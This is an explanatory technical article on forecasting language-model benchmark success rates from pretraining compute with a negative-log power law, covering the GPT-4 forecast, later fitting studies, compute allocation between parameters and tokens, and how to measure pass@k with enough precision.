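# Forecasting benchmark success from pretraining compute with a negative-log power law

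## What is forecast, and the formula used

Training a large language model costs so much that developers can rarely afford to repeat a run, so they want to know beforehand how well the model will do on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a rule for marking the answers. One way to predict this is to train several much smaller models with the same recipe, score each on the benchmark, fit a curve to the scores and extend it to the size of the planned model. The curve discussed here is a power law that relates the negative logarithm of the success rate to the amount of computation used in training.

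Most of that computation goes into pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns from a very large body of text to predict each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. The model learns through many small adjustments to its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. Pretraining compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The usual estimate is six operations per parameter per token, roughly two for making the prediction and four for working out the adjustments. Pretraining a model with 12 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens therefore requires about 6 × 12 billion × 300 billion, or 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP.

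During pretraining, developers watch the loss, which is the average, over many tokens, of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. Loss falls with compute roughly as a power law. A quantity y follows a power law in x when y = A / x^α with A and α fixed, so every tenfold rise in x divides y by 10^α, and a plot of ln y against ln x is a straight line. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this finding was influential less because of the size of the exponents than because the same line holds over many orders of magnitude, which lets developers use models trained with little compute to predict the loss of one trained with much more.

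Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, though. In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) point out that a loss of 1.0 cannot be converted into an accuracy until someone has measured how the two are related on the task at hand. People want to forecast the success rate Q, a number between 0 and 1. Q is the share of benchmark problems that a model gets right or, when the model generates its answers with some randomness, its average probability of getting one right.

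For problems that allow several tries, researchers use pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over the problems. If a model solves a problem in 1% of independent attempts, its pass@1 on that problem is 0.01 and its pass@100 is 1 - 0.99^100, or about 0.63. Both are success rates, but a forecast must use the same k throughout.

### The compute law

The formula is

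-ln Q = E + A / C^α

with three numbers, E, A and α, that come from the fit. The exponent α fixes how fast the compute-dependent term shrinks: a tenfold rise in C multiplies that term by 10^(-α), so α = 0.3 means that ten times the compute cuts it in half. A fixes the term's size. Its value depends on the unit in which one counts C, and it means little by itself. The irreducible term E is what remains however large C becomes, and exp(-E) is the implied ceiling on the success rate. With E = 0.1 the ceiling is 0.905; with E = 0 it is 1.

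Two later studies supply much of the evidence on this law. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues fitted the law with the irreducible term to pass@k on two sets of mathematics problems. They used snapshots of the public Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (December 2025), Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained their own models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and fitted the law without the irreducible term to twelve benchmarks.

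The left side of the formula falls as the model improves. The table gives a few values and the result of taking the logarithm again, which will be useful below.

| Success rate Q | -ln Q | ln(-ln Q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 1.93 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | -0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.29 | -1.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | -2.25 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | -4.60 |

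At the top of the table, raising the success rate Q from one in a thousand to one in a hundred barely changes it on the ordinary scale but lowers -ln Q by 2.3. This is one reason to take the logarithm, since small models often have success rates in this range, and their improvement there is informative about larger models. At the bottom of the table, -ln Q is almost the same as the failure rate 1 - Q. So when a model already has a high success rate, the compute law with E = 0 means that its failure rate approximately follows a power law in compute.

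The shape of the data gives another reason. Krajewski and colleagues first considered a plain power law for accuracy itself. Such a curve can only flatten as compute grows, whereas their measured scores on ARC-Easy (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the sensible end of a short description) curve upwards at low compute and level off later. The logarithm supplies the missing bend. With E = 0, solving the compute law for Q gives

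Q = exp(-A / C^α)

and this traces an S when plotted against log compute. It lies close to 0 while A / C^α is large, rises steeply, and then creeps towards 1. Some calculus puts the steepest point where A / C^α equals 1, that is, at a success rate of 1/e or about 37%. The S is therefore lopsided, with a quicker take-off than landing. Statisticians know it as a Gompertz curve.

If α = 0.3 and a model solves 10% of the problems after 10^21 FLOP, the formula gives 1% at 10^20 FLOP and 0.01% at 10^19. It gives 32% at 10^22, 56% at 10^23, 75% at 10^24 and 86% at 10^25. Someone who had tested only the two models with the least compute on a few hundred problems would probably have seen almost nothing but failures, and might have called the later rise sudden, even though -ln Q halved with each tenfold increase in compute.

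Taking the logarithm once more turns the S into a straight line, again provided that E = 0:

ln(-ln Q) = ln A - α · ln C

The slope is -α and the intercept gives A, so a line drawn by eye is enough for a first fit. Points that bend away from the line show that a pure power law is wrong for that benchmark. A positive E, for example, makes the points flatten out at high compute. Multiple-choice tests cause a different problem at low compute. Guessing among four options already scores about 25%, but the accuracy predicted by the formula approaches zero, so researchers have to correct the scores for chance before fitting. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) similarly says that a direct law with two fitted numbers can fit accuracy when the task is above chance.

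### Where the power law might come from

Hu and colleagues offer a derivation, starting from the loss, of why -ln Q should follow a power law. Suppose a problem has one dominant correct answer, several tokens long. The probability that the model produces it is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Taking the negative logarithm turns that product into a sum, so -ln Q for the problem is the sum of the losses on the individual tokens. If each token's loss falls as a power law in model size, with the same exponent for every token and no irreducible loss, then the sum is a power law with that exponent.

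Small gains in per-token accuracy can greatly raise the chance of getting a whole answer right, because that chance is the product of the per-token probabilities. If a model gets each token of a 20-token answer right with probability 0.9, it gets the whole answer right 12% of the time. At 0.95 per token the figure is 36%, and at 0.99 it is 82%.

Hu and colleagues write their law in terms of the number of parameters N instead of compute C. They trained each model on up to 20 tokens per parameter, so compute is roughly 6 × N × 20N = 120N², and a power law in N becomes a power law in C with half the exponent.

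The derivation's assumptions are strong. A math word problem has many acceptable written solutions, and there is no obvious reason why every token in an answer should become easier at the same rate. The derivation also concerns a single problem, while the forecast concerns the average over a benchmark. It makes the formula plausible but does not establish it. Krajewski and colleagues do not use any such argument. They present their law as an empirical regularity and say they have no mechanistic account of it.

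### The GPT-4 forecast

The formula first appeared in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). According to the report, extensive tuning of the model itself was not feasible for a training run as large as GPT-4's, so the company built training methods that behave predictably from small scale to large. It also hoped that knowing a model's capabilities before training would improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment.

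OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on the company's own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It fitted L(C) = a·C^b + c, where L is the loss, C is the training compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the GPT-4 run started, without using any partial results, and reports that it matched the final loss with high accuracy.

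It then tried something closer to a capability. HumanEval is a set of programming problems, each of which asks for a short function in the language Python. For these OpenAI found an approximate power law,

-E[log(pass rate)] = α·C^(-k)

Some letters in this formula have different meanings from those above. E[...] is the average over a set of problems, not the irreducible term. The report's α corresponds to A above, and its k is the exponent, not the k in pass@k. OpenAI plots compute in units of GPT-4's compute, so C = 1 for GPT-4. C^(-k) is then also 1, so the fitted α is the forecast for GPT-4.

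The forecast extrapolated over about three orders of magnitude of compute. The report's abstract limits the smaller models to no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the release page, OpenAI's *GPT-4*, also gives 1,000 times less. The main text is less clear, because its phrase "at most 1,000× less compute", read literally, would allow a model trained with only slightly less compute than GPT-4.

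OpenAI restricted the fit to problems that every model involved could solve at least once within a large sampling budget, because a pass rate of zero has an infinite negative logarithm and very low rates take an enormous number of samples to estimate. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six difficulty buckets based on how the smaller models had done. The published plot shows the third-easiest bucket, which has 23 problems, and GPT-4 falls very close to the line. According to OpenAI, the predictions for the other five buckets were almost as good, the main exception being the easiest bucket, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

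This was a true forecast because OpenAI registered it before training had finished and used only information from before the run. Schaeffer and colleagues and Krajewski and colleagues instead tested their curves on existing models that they had held back from the fit. For the GPT-4 forecast, OpenAI published only one plot out of six and a sentence about the rest, with no table of errors. It also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so nobody outside the company can redo the fit. OpenAI predicted average log pass rates within buckets, not the 67.0% that GPT-4 scored on HumanEval as a whole, and there is no simple way to convert those rates into the overall score.

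OpenAI warned that performance on a single HumanEval problem may occasionally get worse with scale. The relationship therefore applies to averages over groups of problems, although OpenAI hypothesised that it holds for all the problems in the set. The company also wrote that certain capabilities remain hard to predict, and gave the example of Hindsight Neglect, a task on which GPT-4 reversed a downward trend.

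OpenAI's formula for loss had an irreducible term, but its formula for pass rates did not. The difference may be justified, because text contains randomness that no model can predict, while a good enough model could solve a well-posed programming problem every time. But a missing irreducible term would also produce an error like the one on the easiest bucket. If a model keeps making a few mistakes, a curve that approaches a perfect score will overestimate its pass rate where success is already high. This explanation is a guess, since OpenAI published neither the size of the error nor its cause.

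Schaeffer and colleagues write that they adopted the functional form from the GPT-4 report, but their version adds an irreducible term and differs in one other, less obvious way.

### Averaging before or after the logarithm

OpenAI took the logarithm of the pass rate on each problem and then averaged the logarithms. Schaeffer and colleagues average the pass rates over the benchmark and then take the logarithm, and Krajewski and colleagues also take the logarithm of a benchmark's overall accuracy. The two procedures give very different numbers on a benchmark with both easy and hard problems. For example, if two problems have pass rates of 0.9 and 0.001, the negative logarithms are 0.105 and 6.908, and their mean is 3.51. The mean of the pass rates is 0.4505, and its negative logarithm is 0.80.

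| Pass rates on the two problems | Mean of the negative logs (GPT-4 report) | Negative log of the mean (later papers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.001 | 3.51 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 and 0.01 | 2.36 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 and 0.001 | 3.46 | 0.70 |

In the lower rows, raising the hard problem's pass rate tenfold lowers OpenAI's measure by more than 1 but barely changes the later papers' measure. Raising the easy problem's pass rate from 0.9 to 0.99 changes the later papers' measure more than OpenAI's. Undoing the logarithm converts OpenAI's 3.51 to a success rate of 0.03, the geometric mean of the two pass rates, and the later papers' 0.80 to 0.45, the ordinary average that a benchmark table would report. OpenAI's measure is never smaller than the other, and the two are equal only when all the problems have the same pass rate. OpenAI's buckets will have narrowed the gap, because they group problems of similar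 difficulty, which have similar pass rates.

The fitted exponents also differ. Suppose both problems in the example follow the compute law exactly, each with E = 0 and α = 0.3. The mean of the negative logs then halves with every tenfold increase in compute, and a fit recovers the exponent of 0.3. The negative log of the mean falls from 0.80 to 0.71, 0.55 and 0.35 over three such increases. Fitting a power law to each step separately would give exponents of about 0.05, 0.11 and 0.20, even though both problems follow the same law throughout. The exponent should vary less on a real benchmark with many problems of medium difficulty. Still, an exponent or irreducible term from one kind of fit can't be used in the other, and a curve for the average score depends on which problems are in the benchmark, as Krajewski and colleagues acknowledge.

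Averaging success rates across problems before taking the negative log is more practical for forecasting an ordinary benchmark score. The result converts directly back into Q, and it stays finite even if the small models never solve a few of the problems. However, it may not follow a power law, even when the negative log of the success rate on each problem does.

Hu and colleagues tried to avoid this by fitting a separate curve to each problem and averaging the predicted pass rates. They used models of 0.03 to 1.5 billion parameters to predict the performance of one with 2.4 billion. On HumanEval, with models trained purely on code, the larger model's true pass rate was 5.990%. A single curve for the averaged pass rate predicted 6.550%, and the separate curves predicted 5.987%. Extra information may explain part of the improvement, because the team also used the model's loss on the reference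 answer for problems too hard to yield enough successes. The separate curves were less accurate than the single curve on Emoji Movie, where the model names a film from a row of emoji. The true rate was 0.261%, and the single curve predicted 0.238% while the separate curves predicted 0.311%.

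## Choosing the training runs to fit

The compute law's only input is C, so it predicts the same success rate for any two models with the same C. Everything else that affects the success rate must therefore stay the same across the small runs and the target model (the larger model being predicted), or change with compute by a fixed rule. This includes the training data, the architecture, the training recipe, and the split of compute between parameters N and tokens D. All the models should also be at the same stage of training, because training after pretraining can change benchmark scores.

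### What a fixed recipe means

Bryant and Liu (2026) state in *Practical Scaling Laws* that a fitted law for predicting loss holds only for one family of architectures, one distribution of training data and one recipe. The recipe includes the optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters), the learning-rate schedule (how large the adjustments are at each stage), the batch size (how much text goes into each adjustment) and the procedure for choosing such settings. Before refitting five published collections of language-model runs, they cut each collection down to a single recipe.

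Because the best settings change with the size of the run, Krajewski and colleagues kept the recipe fixed by using the same rules to choose the settings for every run. They made the batch size proportional to the square root of the number of training tokens, starting from 64 at 1.8 billion tokens, so a run with 180 billion tokens would use a batch size of 640. They tuned the learning rate on a small model and carried it over to the larger ones with an established scaling rule. Every network on their list of runs has a width 128 times its number of layers, which ranges from 2 to 44.

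Small irregularities in a training recipe can show up in the results. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) searched over 435 small models and kept those with the lowest loss for their compute. Models trained with between 5.2 × 10^16 and 5.2 × 10^17 FLOP did better than the trend through the others. The researchers suspected that their batch sizes, all powers of two, had given these models more optimizer steps than their neighbours. They dropped these models and chose four configurations that followed the trend of the rest.

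Dropping runs because they are off the trend is a judgement call, and it makes scaling look more regular than it was. But keeping badly matched runs can also distort the forecast. If the smallest models are the worst tuned, for example, the curve will be too steep and the forecast too optimistic.

### Existing checkpoints or new runs

Schaeffer and colleagues used checkpoints, the snapshots that developers save during training, from the public Pythia family. They needed checkpoints at many combinations of N and D, a wide range of compute, and a known token count for each checkpoint. Pythia was the only public family they knew of with all three. Newer families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 3 either have too few intermediate checkpoints to fit a law with five unknowns or lack token counts for each model.

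The researchers took eight checkpoints per model size. The paper's text counts eight sizes, but its compute tables list nine. The checkpoints span about five orders of magnitude of compute, up to the 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP used to fully train the 12-billion-parameter model. The researchers left out some checkpoints with an extremely high ratio of training tokens to parameters, because earlier research had found that such checkpoints behave abnormally.

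This design needs no new training because it reuses someone else's runs, but it has weaknesses. Schedules usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which reduces the loss. A checkpoint from the middle of a run comes before that reduction, so it can be worse than a model whose whole run was planned for that amount of compute. In most of their own experiments, Bryant and Liu addressed this by keeping the learning rate constant after a warm-up and branching off short "cooldown" runs at chosen points, so that one long run supplied several proper end points. Checkpoints from one run also share a random starting point and data order, so eight of them contain less information than eight separate runs would.

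The ratio of tokens to parameters also varies a lot across Pythia checkpoints. The 1-billion-parameter model has used 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP after 300 billion tokens, and the 12-billion-parameter model reaches the same compute after 25 billion. Their ratios are 300 and about 2, but the compute law has to predict the same success rate for both.

Krajewski and colleagues avoided these problems by training their own models and scoring each one at the end of its run. Their 130 runs cover 48 compute budgets and five token-to-parameter ratios, roughly 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 according to their list of runs. The largest model has 17.6 billion parameters and was trained on 357 billion tokens, using 3.77 × 10^22 FLOP. They fitted the compute law only to the runs with a ratio of 20, which is close to the best ratio for loss according to the Chinchilla study, an analysis of how to divide a compute budget.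 All the models in the main experiment trained on the same mixture of 75% general web text, 15% code and 10% mathematical reasoning.

This is the better design for a forecast because it resembles what a developer would do before a large run, but it takes far more compute and covers only one training recipe. The team did not try mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, or other optimisers and schedules. It warns that the exponents may depend on the recipe.

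### Changing the training data

Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, to see whether their results depended on the data mixture. They kept the rest of the setup and the ratio of 20, and used 44 compute budgets between 10^18 and 6 × 10^21 FLOP. On eight benchmarks, the models rose more than ten percentage points above chance, and the compute law again fitted well. The trends in general question answering still held, but on code and mathematics the models performed no better than chance.

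The formula can describe models trained on different data, but each fitted curve applies only to the data mixture it was fitted on. A curve fitted to mathematics scores from the original mixture predicts steady improvement as C grows, but the C4 models did not improve as C increased by more than three orders of magnitude. The evidence for C4 is also weaker than for the main mixture, because the team reports how well the curves fit these models but not how well they predict larger ones left out of the fit.

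*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) also suggests that data is the main thing to control. It uses more than 6,000 checkpoints to plot models' loss on general text against their loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. Changing the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens, had little effect, as did replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which has a very different architecture. Even removing duplicates from the Pile, Pythia's training data, shifted the curve slightly. This supports the decision by Schaeffer and colleagues to use only the Pythia models trained on the version with duplicates.

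Architecture can still matter for the compute law, because neither axis of those plots shows compute. Suppose one architecture needs twice as much compute as another to reach any given loss. Both could lie on the same loss-to-loss curve, but a compute law fitted to one would give wrong forecasts for the other. Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that laws relating compute to loss depend on the data, the architecture and the optimisation settings.

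### A law in parameters and tokens

Even with all of this fixed, developers can spend the same compute in different ways. By the estimate C ≈ 6ND, a budget of 2.16 × 10^22 FLOP pays for 12 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, as in the largest Pythia model, but also for 6 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens, or 24 billion and 150 billion. The token-to-parameter ratios are 25, 100 and 6.25. To predict different success rates for these models, Schaeffer and colleagues also fitted a law with two inputs, which they adapted from the Chinchilla formula for loss:

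-ln Q = E + a/N^β + b/D^γ

The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too few tokens. The values of a, b, β, γ and the irreducible term E come from the fit. Using this law means assuming that the two added losses sum and that D counts mostly new text. Bryant and Liu point out that the Chinchilla form cannot distinguish tokens processed from different tokens available, so it is inaccurate when a model makes many passes over a small data set.

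The compute law follows from this law if developers always choose the best split. For a given C, the product ND is fixed at C/6, so D = C/(6N). Making the model larger shrinks a/N^β but leaves fewer tokens, so b/D^γ grows. The sum is very large when N is either tiny or huge, and it has one minimum in between. Setting its derivative with respect to N to zero and multiplying by N gives the condition for that minimum:

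β · a/N^β = γ · b/D^γ

Substituting D = C/(6N) and solving for N gives the best model size N*, and dividing C/6 by N* gives the best number of tokens D*:

N* = (βa / γb)^(1/(β+γ)) · (C/6)^(γ/(β+γ))

D* = (γb / βa)^(1/(β+γ)) · (C/6)^(β/(β+γ))

Now put these back into the law. Raising N* to the power -β turns its dependence on C into C^(-βγ/(β+γ)). Raising D* to the power -γ gives exactly the same power of C. The two costs therefore shrink in step, and their sum is a single power law:

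-ln Q = E + A / C^α, with α = βγ/(β+γ)

This is the compute law, with the same E as before. The exponent α is smaller than both β and γ because any increase in compute is split between adding parameters and adding tokens. If β = γ = 0.4, then α = 0.2, and a tenfold increase in compute cuts the compute-dependent term by 37%.

The constant works out as

A = (β+γ) · β^(-β/(β+γ)) · γ^(-γ/(β+γ)) · a^(γ/(β+γ)) · b^(β/(β+γ)) · 6^α

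The formula for A is easy to check when β = γ. The two terms are then equal at the best split, and each is √(ab) · (6/C)^(β/2), so A = 2 · √(ab) · 6^(β/2). The general formula in the appendix by Schaeffer and colleagues gives the same result, but a remark below it mistakenly includes an extra factor of 1/β, which would make A 2.5 times too large when β = 0.4. The factor of 6 affects only A. If every run actually used 7 operations per parameter per token, the fitted A would account for the difference and the forecasts would not change.

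The derivation applies to models with the best split between N and D, and many Pythia checkpoints are far from it. This may be why the two laws give different irreducible terms, which should be the same. For single attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Schaeffer and colleagues obtained about 2 from the compute law and 3.87 from the law in N and D. These values correspond to maximum success rates of about 14% and 2%, so at least one of them is not a real limit.

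### The cost of a poor split

Let r be a model's size divided by the best size for its compute, N/N*. Because ND is fixed, the model then has D*/r tokens. Its parameter cost is r^(-β) times what it would be at the best split, and its token cost is r^γ times as large. The condition for the minimum also fixes the shares of the two costs at the best split, which are γ/(β+γ) for parameters and β/(β+γ) for tokens. The whole compute-dependent term is therefore multiplied by

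Φ = γ/(β+γ) · r^(-β) + β/(β+γ) · r^γ

Schaeffer and colleagues call this the misallocation penalty. It equals 1 when r = 1 and is larger otherwise. It can also be expressed as effective compute, the amount a model with the best split would need to do equally well. Setting A/C_eff^α equal to Φ · A/C^α gives C_eff = C · Φ^(-1/α).

If β = γ = 0.4 and a model is a quarter of the best size, then Φ = ½ · (4^0.4 + 4^(-0.4)) = ½ · (1.741 + 0.574), or about 1.16. Since 1/α is 5, effective compute is 1.158^(-5), or about 48%, of the compute the developer used. The table gives other cases with the same exponents. The last column shows the success rate of a model that would have scored 50% with the best split, assuming E = 0.

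| Model size relative to best | Token-to-parameter ratio relative to best | Penalty Φ | Effective compute | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 100% | 50% |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.04 | 83% | 49% |
| 1/4 | 16 | 1.16 | 48% | 45% |
| 1/8 | 64 | 1.37 | 21% | 39% |

The penalty is small near the best split and grows quickly farther from it. This agrees with Gadre and colleagues' observation that, in terms of loss, models with 10, 20, 40 or 80 tokens per parameter were all roughly equally efficient. The best ratio may therefore be a range rather than a single value.

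Developers often go well beyond that range because a smaller model is cheaper to run. Gadre and colleagues give the example of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, which has a ratio of 290. If the best ratio is 20, this is close to the third row of the table, so a forecast made from small models with a ratio of 20 would be about five percentage points too high for such a model, even if the curve were perfect.

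### Keeping the ratio fixed

The simplest solution is to give the small runs the same token-to-parameter ratio as the planned model. The ratio does not have to be the best one. Write the ratio as m, so that D = mN and C = 6mN². Then N = (C/6m)^(1/2) and D = (mC/6)^(1/2), and the law becomes

-ln Q = E + a · (6m/C)^(β/2) + b · (6/(mC))^(γ/2)

If β = γ, both terms have the exponent β/2, which is also the exponent for the best split. A poor ratio then raises A but doesn't change α, so the compute law still holds exactly. Gadre and colleagues found this pattern for loss in 104 models trained on three data sets. After they subtracted the irreducible loss, the plots of log loss against log compute were nearly parallel lines for ratios from 20 to 640. At a ratio of 5, the results became unreliable and fell off the trend.

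If β and γ differ, the term with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly and eventually makes up nearly all of the sum, so the exponent at high compute is min(β,γ)/2. This is lower than βγ/(β+γ), because a fixed ratio prevents the developer from moving compute towards whichever input has become the bottleneck. With β = 0.6 and γ = 0.3, for example, the exponent is 0.2 with the best split at every budget and 0.15 at high compute with a fixed ratio.

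The slope declines gradually as compute increases. At any given compute, it is an average of β/2 and γ/2, weighted by the current sizes of the two terms. Small runs therefore show a steeper slope than large ones, and a forecast based on them will be slightly too high. Suppose β = 0.6, γ = 0.3 and E = 0, and that both terms equal 0.5 at the largest of the small runs, so that its success rate is 37%. The slope there is 0.225. Extending it over a hundredfold increase in compute gives a forecast of 70.1%, while the law gives 68.6%. Most benchmarks are noisy enough to hide an error of that size.

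In the fits by Krajewski and colleagues, the exponents β and γ appear to be close on some benchmarks and far apart on others. The table shows four of their twelve benchmarks, with the exponents and best ratios that follow from the published coefficients. LBPP is a set of programming problems on which all of their models scored low.

| Benchmark | β | γ | α with the best split | Long-run exponent at a fixed ratio | Best ratio at 6 × 10^21 FLOP |
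|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 0.375 | 0.381 | 0.189 | 0.187 | 4 |
| HellaSwag | 0.713 | 0.448 | 0.275 | 0.224 | 23 |
| GSM8K | 0.821 | 0.651 | 0.363 | 0.325 | 20 |
| LBPP | 0.715 | 0.162 | 0.132 | 0.081 | 74 |

The best split apparently depends on the benchmark, so no single model could have a split that is optimal for all four. The team published no uncertainties for these rough numbers, and the value of 4 for ARC-Easy is outside the range of ratios it tested. Still, they are a reason not to assume that the ratio that minimises loss is best for every benchmark.

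### Predicting across ratios

A developer who has not settled on a ratio, or whose existing runs have different ratios, can fit the law in N and D instead. Krajewski and colleagues tested this version without the irreducible term. They fitted the law after holding back all runs with more than 6 × 10^21 FLOP or a ratio of 160. The mean relative error was 4.05% on the runs used in the fit and 6.42% on the held-back runs, where predictions were off by an average of 1.8 percentage points.

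That is a good result for a law with four fitted numbers per benchmark, but it averages over two kinds of held-back model. Some were larger than any in the fit, and others were small models trained on unusually many tokens, a few of them using less than 10^19 FLOP. The average does not show how well the law predicted the large models alone, which matter most for a forecast.

Schaeffer and colleagues found that the law in N and D fitted the full set of Pythia checkpoints, whose ratios of tokens to parameters vary widely, more closely than the compute law did. This may be partly because it has two more fitted constants. Its errors were comparatively large for the checkpoints with the most compute. When they used lower-compute checkpoints to predict the finished 12-billion-parameter model, the law in N and D was slightly more accurate than the compute law for small numbers of attempts per problem,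 but no more accurate for large numbers. The law's main strength is predicting models with unusual ratios, and this test did little to measure that because the finished model's ratio is 25, near the value usually recommended.

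## Measuring the success rates

The logarithm magnifies differences between low success rates, including those caused by measurement error. Fitting the compute law therefore requires more careful measurement than an ordinary benchmark table does, especially for weak models, which may score zero.

### Estimating pass@k

Suppose a model writes n answers to a problem and s of them are correct. The natural estimate of its chance of success in one attempt is s/n. For k attempts, one could put that estimate into 1 - (1 - s/n)^k, but when k is more than 1 the result is too low on average. Schaeffer and colleagues instead use an unbiased estimator that Chen and colleagues published in 2021 along with HumanEval:

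pass@k = 1 - C(n-s, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, not compute, so the fraction is the share of groups of k answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 groups of three, and C(8, 3) = 56 of them contain only wrong answers. The estimate is 1 - 56/120, or 0.533, while the simpler formula gives 0.488. If fewer than k answers are wrong, every group contains a correct one and the estimate is 1.

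The estimator needs at least k answers per problem. Schaeffer and colleagues used values of k up to 10,000 with at least 16,384 answers, and C(16384, 10000) has more than 4,700 digits. A program can avoid such large numbers by computing the fraction as a product of the factors 1 - k/j, with j running from n - s + 1 to n. In the example, this is (1 - 3/9) × (1 - 3/10) = 56/120 ≈ 0.467.

The order of the steps matters. The estimator is applied to each problem separately, the estimates are averaged to give the benchmark's success rate, and the logarithm is taken last. Suppose a model solves one problem in half of its attempts and never solves another. Its pass@10 is 0.999 on the first and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.50. Averaging the single-attempt rates first would give 0.25, which converts to a pass@10 of 0.94.

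An unbiased estimate can still be very imprecise. When k is close to n, the estimate for a hard problem changes in large steps. With 16,384 answers and k = 10,000, the estimate is 0 if no answers are correct, 0.61 if one is, and 0.85 if two are. Averaging over many problems smooths this out, but the estimate for any single problem with a pass rate near one in 10,000 depends largely on chance.

Measured success rates also depend on the sampling settings. Schaeffer and colleagues sampled every answer at a temperature of 1.0, drawing tokens with exactly the probabilities the model gave them. A forecast made at one temperature does not apply to scores measured at another. The only sampling setting they varied was k, the number of attempts per problem, which also changes the shape of the fitted curve.

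### Resolution and noise

A success rate measured in n independent trials has a standard error of √(Q(1-Q)/n). A small error in Q changes -ln Q by about that error divided by Q, so

standard error of -ln Q ≈ √((1-Q) / (nQ))

HumanEval has 164 problems. If a model attempts each one once and its true success rate is 1%, the standard error of -ln Q is about 0.78. One standard error on either side of the true value covers success rates from 0.5% to 2.2%. The table gives results for other success rates, also with 164 trials. Its last column is the standard error of the logarithm of -ln Q, which is linear in log compute under the compute law with E = 0.

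| Success rate Q | Expected successes | Chance of no success | Standard error of -ln Q | Standard error of ln(-ln Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.16 | 85% | 2.5 | 0.36 |
| 0.01 | 1.6 | 19% | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | 16 | almost 0 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 82 | almost 0 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 148 | almost 0 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 162 | almost 0 | 0.01 | 0.78 |

The formula is unreliable in the top two rows because there are hardly any successes. For scores near 100%, -ln Q is close to zero, so even a small error is a large fraction of it, although these scores look precise in the fourth column.

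At low success rates, the standard error of -ln Q is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of successes. Ten successes give a standard error of 0.32, and a hundred give 0.1. Getting a hundred successes takes about 10,000 trials at a success rate of 1% and about 100,000 at 0.1%.

With n answers to a problem, Schaeffer and colleagues put the smallest measurable pass rate at 1/n. A lower rate will probably appear to be zero. When the true rate is exactly 1/n, the chance of seeing no success is about 37%, and at half that rate it is about 61%.

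A score of zero in 164 trials still puts an upper bound on the success rate of about 3/164, or 1.8%, at 95% confidence, so -ln Q is probably above 4. Dropping the models that scored zero biases the fit, because it keeps only the weak models that got lucky. The lowest possible score above zero is 1/164, or 0.61%, so a model with a true success rate of 0.1% either disappears from the data or enters it with a score at least six times too high.

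### Too few answers or too few problems

The formula for the standard error holds for one answer to each of n randomly drawn problems. It does not hold for many answers to the same few problems, because a hard problem stays hard however often the model tries it. With M problems and n answers to each, the variance of the measured success rate is

V/M + W/(Mn)

V is the variance of the true pass rates across problems, and W is the average of p(1-p), where p is the pass rate on a single problem. Sampling more answers per problem shrinks only the second term.

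Suppose a model has a pass rate of 0.91 on a tenth of the problems and 0.01 on the rest, so its mean pass rate Q is 0.1. Then V, the variance of the pass rate across problems, is 0.0729, and W, the average variance of a single answer within a problem, is 0.0171. With 128 problems and one answer to each, the standard error of -ln Q is 0.27. With 16,384 answers to each problem, it is still 0.24, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the choice of problems.

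Schaeffer and colleagues drew 128 problems at random from GSM8K and another 128 from MATH, a set of competition problems, and tested every checkpoint on the same ones. The target model was tested on those problems too, so their test of the forecasts is fair. But a forecast of the score on all of GSM8K would be less certain than their plots suggest, because an unusually easy draw of problems would raise all the models' scores together and the points would still lie on a smooth curve.

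Spreading the answers over more problems would have measured single-attempt success better. The minimum of 16,384 answers to each of 128 problems comes to about 2.1 million per checkpoint, enough to try each of GSM8K's 8,500 problems 247 times. But pass@10,000 requires at least 10,000 answers to every problem, so measuring success at large k on a limited budget means using few problems.

Training also adds noise, since a second run with a different random seed would produce a slightly different model. Only more training runs can reduce this noise.

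### The cost of sampling

Schaeffer and colleagues drew at least 2^14 = 16,384 answers per problem from each checkpoint, then continued until they had ten successes or 2^15 = 32,768 answers. They report about 500 million answers for GSM8K and 400 million for MATH, and think more would have helped.

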